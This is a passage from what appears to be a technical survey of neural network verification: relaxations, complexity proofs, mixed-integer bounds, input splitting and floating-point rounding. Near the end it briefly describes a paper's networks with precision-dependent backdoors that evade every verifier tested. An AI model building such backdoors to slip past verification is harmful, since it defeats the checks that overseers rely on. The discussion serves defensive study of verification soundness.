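| IBP | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepPoly | Yes | Yes | Left open | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Left open | No |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The monotone and convex functions in the table are also piecewise linear. A tighter method can also be exact for more networks that compute the same function. A convex function of one input with n linear pieces has n − 1 kinks. We can write it as a linear function plus one ReLU per kink, and choose whether each ReLU is active to the left or right of its kink. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ choices. DeepPoly with a lower slope of 0 is exact for only one sum of such ReLUs without the linear term.

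The triangle relaxation fails for the maximum because it adds the bound on a ReLU to an input that also affects that ReLU. If we write the maximum as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), its upper bound on the unit square is

x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1). IBP gives 2, and the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues prove that every other finite ReLU network for the maximum has the same problem. Such a network has finitely many linear regions, so some point on the diagonal x1 = x2 has a small box around it in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. On this box, they simplify the network to a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x1 − x2) without loosening its triangle bounds. To compute the maximum, the simplified network must be x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), whose bounds are loose by the calculation above, scaled to the box.

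A multi-neuron relaxation can use the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 on the unit square, which gives the exact upper bound of 1. More generally, a relaxation that computes the convex hull of a whole hidden layer is exact for every network with one hidden layer, because the output is linear in the input and the hidden units, and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum on a set as on its convex hull. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* extends the example to the maximum of d inputs by repeatedly taking the maximum of two numbers.

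The paper also proves that for every continuous piecewise linear function and every convex input polytope, some network is exact under the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. It contrasts this with the impossibility result for methods that treat each ReLU separately, but that result requires one network to be exact on every box. The network in the positive result is built for one given polytope, by clipping the output at its known extremes. For one given box, clipping makes even IBP exact. On the unit square, clip(x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)) computes the maximum of x1 and x2, and the clip reduces IBP's interval from [0, 2] to [0, 1].

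Even the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is loose for some networks. In the paper's example, the inputs range over [−1, 1] and the hidden units are

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5), u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

Later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose true minimum over the reachable hidden points is 1. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give the hidden points (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any convex set that contains all the reachable hidden points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). The output at (1, 1) is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by a large constant makes the error as large as we like.

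Treating several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless we treat all of them together. Suppose each group can contain at most a fixed fraction of the network's layers. For any such fraction less than 1, the paper inserts enough identity layers between the two halves of such a network that no group includes layers from both halves, and the same error returns.

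## Deciding and certifying minimality for a given network

In practice the network and the input box are usually fixed, and we want to know whether the box that IBP returns for them is minimal. IBP is sound, so no output lies beyond its bounds. To prove the box minimal, we still have to find, for each bound, an input that attains it, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

### NP and coNP

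A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. It is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof.

For a ReLU network with rational weights, deciding whether some input gives an output of at least c is in NP. Such an input is itself the proof, and if one exists, there is one at a vertex of a linear region whose coordinates have polynomial length. Deciding whether every output is at most c is in coNP, because a single input with an output above c proves that the answer is "no".

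Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues express the minimality of an interval [a, b] for one output as three conditions: some input x gives f(x) = a, some input y gives f(y) = b, and every input z gives a value between a and b. The first two conditions are in NP and the third is in coNP. An IBP interval always satisfies the third, so deciding whether it is minimal only requires searching for x and y.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

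### Verification is hard even for very simple networks

3-SAT is the standard NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of clauses, each with three literals, where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause. Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into a question about ReLU networks in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) cites that paper as establishing that verification is NP-complete. Strictly, deciding whether some input violates a given property is NP-complete, while deciding whether every input satisfies it is coNP-complete.

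*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) later proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplied a polynomial bound missing from an earlier proof that the problem is in NP, and extended the proof of membership in NP to all piecewise linear activations.

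Limiting the number of inputs helps only a little. With d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, we can list all the linear regions, of which there are O(nᵈᴸ). For five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, nᵈᴸ is 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that if the exponential time hypothesis holds (3-SAT takes exponential time), this enumeration is essentially optimal, because for a fixed number of layers the exponent must grow in proportion to d. The paper also proves that approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard.

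*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for deep networks with one input in [0, 1] and only four units per layer. The proof stores all the truth values in the input's base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, the four assignments are the inputs 0.3125, 0.4375, 0.8125 and 0.9375. The encoding needs gaps between these numbers because a ReLU network is continuous and can't jump from one digit to the next. Most inputs are not valid codes, so the network also computes an error that is zero only near the 2ⁿ valid codes for n variables. At width 1 the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because such a network is monotone and has few linear pieces. Widths 2 and 3 remain open for inputs from the whole interval.

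A network used as a controller runs repeatedly, and its outputs affect its later inputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies networks of width 4 applied repeatedly to their own output. Approximating the worst output over T rounds with error below 1/4 is NP-hard if T is polynomial in the size of the problem. If T can be exponentially large, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P = NP. With no limit on the number of rounds, the problem is undecidable.

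All these proofs rely on carefully chosen weights, but according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), small random errors in the weights do not eliminate the hard cases.

### Does any input attain the IBP bound?

These results concern arbitrary thresholds. An IBP bound is one particular threshold, and for a network with one hidden layer, we can decide in polynomial time whether some input attains it.

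As before, we work backwards from the bound to the requirements an input must meet to reach it. With one hidden layer, each requirement either fixes an input coordinate at one end of its range or is a linear inequality in the coordinates, so together they form a linear program. For the bound y2 ≤ 4 in the small network, the program has no solution, so no input reaches 4. This test doesn't measure how loose the bound is, and finding the true maximum is NP-hard even for one hidden layer.

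With two hidden layers, deciding attainment is NP-hard too. Take a 3-SAT formula with n variables and three different variables in each clause, and let x_i range over [0, 1], where 0 means false and 1 means true. Define

y = −Σ ReLU(x_i − 2·ReLU(x_i − 1/2)) − Σ ReLU(1 − s_c).

The first sum is over the variables and the second is over the clauses. The term s_c is the sum of the literals in clause c, with a negated variable x_i written as 1 − x_i. For the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3", the term in the second sum is ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3) = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3). Since x_i = ReLU(x_i) on the box, the first layer can pass the inputs on unchanged, so this is a network with two hidden layers.

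IBP bounds the inner ReLU by [0, 1/2], so it bounds x_i minus twice the inner ReLU by [−1, 1] and the outer ReLU by [0, 1]. Each clause term has a pre-activation in [−2, 1], so it also lies in [0, 1]. IBP's upper bound on y is therefore 0.

An input attains this bound only if every term is 0. The expression inside each outer ReLU of the first sum equals x_i up to 1/2 and 1 − x_i above 1/2, so it is 0 only when x_i is 0 or 1. A clause term is 0 only when the clause's literals sum to at least 1, which for inputs of 0 and 1 means that at least one literal is true. So the inputs that attain the bound are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula, and any method that decides whether any input attains an IBP bound also decides 3-SAT. Deciding whether some output reaches a given value is in NP, so the problem is NP-complete.

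In this network the whole IBP interval is never minimal, because IBP allows each term of the first sum to reach 1 when it can only reach 1/2, which makes the lower bound on y too low. One more ReLU removes this problem. Let

z = ReLU(1 + y).

IBP gives z the interval [0, 1]. Setting every x_i to 1/2 gives y = −n/2, which is at most −1.5 because a clause has three different variables, so z = 0, which attains the lower bound. Some input attains the upper bound exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether an IBP box is minimal is therefore NP-complete, even with a single output.

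If the formula is not satisfiable, z is 0 for every input. Rounding each x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1 moves it by some distance d_i. Some clause is false after rounding, so its three literals had the values d_a, d_b and d_c before rounding. The first sum contains these three distances, and the clause term is at least 1 − d_a − d_b − d_c. Together they add up to at least 1, so y is at most −1 and z is 0.

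The propagation tightness of z is thus either 1 or 0, and deciding which is as hard as solving 3-SAT. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues use a similar translation, also with 1 − x for a negated variable, but their theorem is about approximating the true maximum rather than attaining an IBP bound. The network for z gives their threshold of 1/2 for ReLU networks, because its maximum is either 1 or 0 and any estimate with an error below 1/2 would show whether the formula is satisfiable.

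The witnesses for a minimal IBP box are always a short proof that it is minimal. If NP and coNP differ, as most computer scientists believe, some loose IBP boxes have no short proof that they are loose.

### Inner and outer bounds

None of this implies that a particular trained network is hard to analyse. In practice, we can evaluate the network at some input to get an inner bound on each side of the minimal box, and use a sound method to get an outer bound. If the two differ by at most δ for every lower and upper bound, each side of the outer box is within δ of minimal.

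Random sampling is the simplest way to get inner bounds, but it can leave a large gap. *BERN-NN-IBF*, by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, compared verifiers on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and labelled the extreme outputs from 100,000 sampled inputs "true bounds", though they are only inner bounds. These networks have five inputs, so the samples may come close, but sampling gets worse as the number of inputs grows. For example, a network that adds up 100 inputs from [0, 1] has a maximum of 100, but the sum of 100 random inputs is usually within a few units of 50, and the largest of 100,000 such sums is typically about 63. Following the gradient would reach the maximum in this case.

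A gradient search can also get stuck. For y2 in the small network, suppose the search starts at (−0.5, 0). Both hidden units are inactive there, so y2 = 0 and the gradient is 0. Output range analysis, the computation of an output's minimum and maximum, can deal with this by alternating between a local search and an exact solver:

1. The search stops at 0, so we ask the solver for an input with y2 ≥ 0.1. It might return (0.05, 0).
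2. The search resumes from there with the gradient (2, 0), moves to (1, 0) and stops at y2 = 2.
3. We ask the solver for an input with y2 ≥ 2.1, and it proves that none exists.

The maximum is therefore at least 2 and below 2.1. The lower bound of 0 has a witness, so [0, 2.1] is minimal to within 0.1. Each successful query raises the inner bound by at least 0.1, so the process ends.

### Closing the gap with mixed-integer programming

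The exact solver can use mixed-integer programming, the method with which Mao and colleagues checked local tightness. For a ReLU unit h with pre-activation t in [l, u], where l < 0 < u, Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, give the standard encoding:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ t − l(1 − s), h ≤ u·s, with s equal to 0 or 1.

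If s = 1, the constraints force h = t, and if s = 0, they force h = 0. Solvers first let s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program and an outer bound. If that bound is not good enough, they use branch and bound, fixing one s at a time and solving again.

In the small network, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2]. With no s fixed, the constraints imply h ≤ (t + 2)/2 for each unit, so y2 is at most x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The solver then proceeds as follows:

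| Units fixed so far | Upper bound on y2 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3 |
| h1 inactive | 2 |
| h1 active | 3 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2 |

The input (1, 0) gives y2 = 2, so the solver can drop any case whose upper bound is at most 2. The case with h1 inactive needs no further work, and splitting the case with h1 active in two leaves no cases to check. The outer bound is now 2, δ is 0, and the box is minimal. If we had stopped after the first linear program, we would still know that the minimal upper bound is between 2 and 3.

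For a network with m outputs, the minimal box takes 2m such optimizations. Sosnin and Tsay also consider the minimal bounds of the hidden units, which take two mixed-integer programs per unit. The programs for later layers can be almost as hard as the original problem. The encoding needs some valid l and u for each unit before the solver starts, and most studies get them from IBP. Narrower intervals make the linear programs tighter and the solver faster, so it is often worth improving the hidden bounds first with a faster method, such as leaving every s free or optimizing over one layer at a time. At a fixed width, the time for the layer-by-layer version grows linearly with depth, while the time for the full version grows exponentially.

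No fast method for computing outer bounds is always the most accurate. On six small control networks, Fatnassi and colleagues compared an interval method that tracks linear expressions, the bound propagation of α-CROWN, and two versions of their own method, which encloses each ReLU between polynomials. In their table, the newer polynomial version gave the most accurate bounds on three networks, α-CROWN on two, and the older version on one, although they write that the newer version was always the most accurate. The interval method took about 0.01 seconds, α-CROWN 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, and the newer polynomial version 0.2 to 7.7 seconds. All these intervals are sound, so we can intersect them before starting an exact search.

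### Using a verifier to find bounds

Complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN decide whether a network satisfies a given property. The annual VNN-COMP competition compares such tools on shared benchmarks. We can use a verifier to find bounds by checking whether y ≤ c for a c halfway between the inner and outer bounds. A proof lowers the outer bound to c, and a counterexample raises the inner bound above c, so either result at least halves the gap. For y2, the gap between the inner bound of 2 and the IBP bound of 4 falls below 0.01 within eight checks.

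The procedure stalls when the verifier runs out of time, as it did on many images in De Palma's tests of adversarially trained networks. When every attack on an image fails but the verifier can't certify it, the attack's inner bound on some score difference is negative and the verifier's outer bound is not. The minimal bound lies between them, and robustness depends on its sign. A certificate would prove only that the minimal bound is negative, while proving minimality also requires finding its value.

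### Splitting the input box

We can also tighten the outer bounds by splitting the input box, running IBP on every piece and enclosing all the results in one box. Wang and colleagues bound the excess width that remains. Suppose that IBP's output interval is never more than L times as wide as the widest side of the box it receives. If the widest side of the whole input box is w and we cut every side into N equal parts, the excess width is at most

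2·L·w/N.

The piece with the highest IBP upper bound has an IBP interval at most L·w/N wide. That interval contains at least one true output, which can't exceed the true maximum, so the upper bound is at most L·w/N too high. By the same argument, the lower bound is at most L·w/N too low, which gives the factor of 2.

Wang and colleagues' printed formula for the pieces combines the first part of every input, then the second part of every input, and so on. That gives only N pieces along a diagonal of the box, but covering a box with d inputs requires all Nᵈ combinations.

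L describes IBP and can be much larger than the network's own Lipschitz constant. For the ten reflections, L is 32 and the network's constant is 1.

For y2 on the square, L = 4 and w = 2, so the theorem allows an excess width of 16/N. The actual excess is smaller. On a piece where x1 reaches 1 and x2 ranges over [c, c + 2/N], IBP's upper bounds on h1 and h2 are 1 + c + 2/N and 1 − c, which gives

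y2 ≤ 2 + 2/N.

The bound approaches 2 as N grows but never reaches it, because however small the piece, IBP uses the upper end of x2 for h1 and the lower end for h2.

This matters less for verification than for minimality. In the steering example, where the true range is [6, 16], cutting both sides into N parts gives [6 − 6/N, 16 + 6/N]. With N = 2 this is [3, 19], which proves that the angle never exceeds 20. Finitely many pieces are enough to prove any property that holds with a margin, but they can't prove that 16 is the minimal upper bound, because 16 + 6/N is greater than 16 for every N.

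Which side we cut also matters. Cutting only x2 into N parts gives the same bound of 2 + 2/N for y2 with N pieces instead of N². Cutting only x1 leaves the bound at 4. To choose a side, ReluVal multiplies its width by the largest size that the derivative can have. This gives 4 for x1 and 2 for x2, so the rule favours x1, which has more influence on the output but contributes nothing to the looseness. (ReluVal's monotonicity check would spare it this mistake, since y2 never falls as x1 rises.)

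A piece needs no more splitting if its IBP interval lies between the inner bounds, because the piece can't change the result. For y2, the inner bounds are 0 and 2, and IBP gives [0, 2] on the half of the square where x1 ≤ 0, so that half needs no more splitting. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* also uses simulated outputs to guide interval analysis. On a model of a robot arm, its method reached the same result as an earlier one with about 3% of the computation.

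ReluVal combines splitting with symbolic intervals, which keep each unit as a linear expression in the inputs until they reach an undecided ReLU. In 2018, it took less than four hours on an eight-core machine to prove a property of a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Reluplex had not settled that property after five days. Symbolic intervals are exact on a piece where every ReLU is decided. For example, where x1 is in [0.5, 1] and x2 is in [−0.5, 0.5], they reduce y2 to 2·x1 and return [1, 2], while plain IBP gives an upper bound of 3.

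But they don't settle y2 on the whole square either. In the corner piece where both inputs range over [1 − w, 1], the sign of x1 − x2 is undecided, and ReluVal replaces h2 by the interval [0, w]. The upper bound is then 2 + w, however small the piece. Branch and bound on the ReLUs finishes after finitely many cases because each hidden unit has only two states. In the small network it needed three cases.

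### Rounding

The bounds so far assume exact arithmetic. If the verifier and the deployed network both round, the largest output may have three different values: one in exact arithmetic, one in the verifier and one in the deployed network.

Suppose a network computes y = x1 + x2, with x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [0, 2⁻³⁰]. The true maximum is 1 + 2⁻³⁰. The next single-precision number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so a verifier that rounds upward reports that as the bound. A deployed network that rounds to the nearest number never outputs more than 1. No input attains the reported bound, either in exact arithmetic or on the hardware, even though IBP is exact for this network. In practice, outward rounding therefore gives a box that is minimal to within a small δ, which has to include the rounding error.

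Rounding errors also matter when we evaluate the network at a witness. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the computed output may be above the true output, and then it is not a valid inner bound on the maximum. To avoid this, we can run outward-rounded IBP on a box of radius 0 around the witness. The resulting interval contains the true output, so its lower end is a valid inner bound on the maximum and its upper end is a valid inner bound on the minimum.

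A deployed network can also produce outputs that an analysis in exact arithmetic rules out. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. If a network computes 2²⁴ + x − 2²⁴ for an input x in [0.5, 1], its minimal output interval in exact arithmetic is [0.5, 1], but in single precision it outputs 0 for every x.

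A more precise verifier doesn't help, because interval arithmetic on this sum in double precision also returns [0.5, 1], which misses the output 0. A verifier that uses single precision, rounds outward and follows the network's order of operations gets [0, 2], which includes 0. But if it subtracts 2²⁴ from 2²⁴ before adding x, it misses 0.

The paper therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs of the deployed network. These outputs can differ greatly from the exact ones, because the result of a sum like the one above can depend on the hardware's precision or order of operations, and later layers can multiply that result by any weight. The paper presents networks with backdoors of this kind, which behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their predictions in a chosen environment. Every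 verifier tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed networks correctly.

Witnesses are easy to use with a deployed network, because we can run it on the actual hardware, and any output it produces is a valid inner bound on what it can produce. If the order of additions varies between runs, the same witness may give different outputs. A sound outer bound has to cover every order the hardware might use, and the paper argues that computing one is significantly harder than bounding the exact outputs. Complexity results also suggest that finite precision makes verification harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic of limited width is PSPACE-complete when the property refers to individual bits. PSPACE contains all problems a computer can solve with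 a polynomial amount of memory, including everything in NP and coNP.

Fixed-point arithmetic may make it possible to compute sound bounds for deployed networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* cites work that implements networks in this arithmetic with a bounded rounding error. If a deployed output can differ from the exact one by at most η, widening each exact bound by η gives a sound box for the deployed network. A witness for the exact bound then shows that the widened bound is within 2η of the deployed network's tightest bound.
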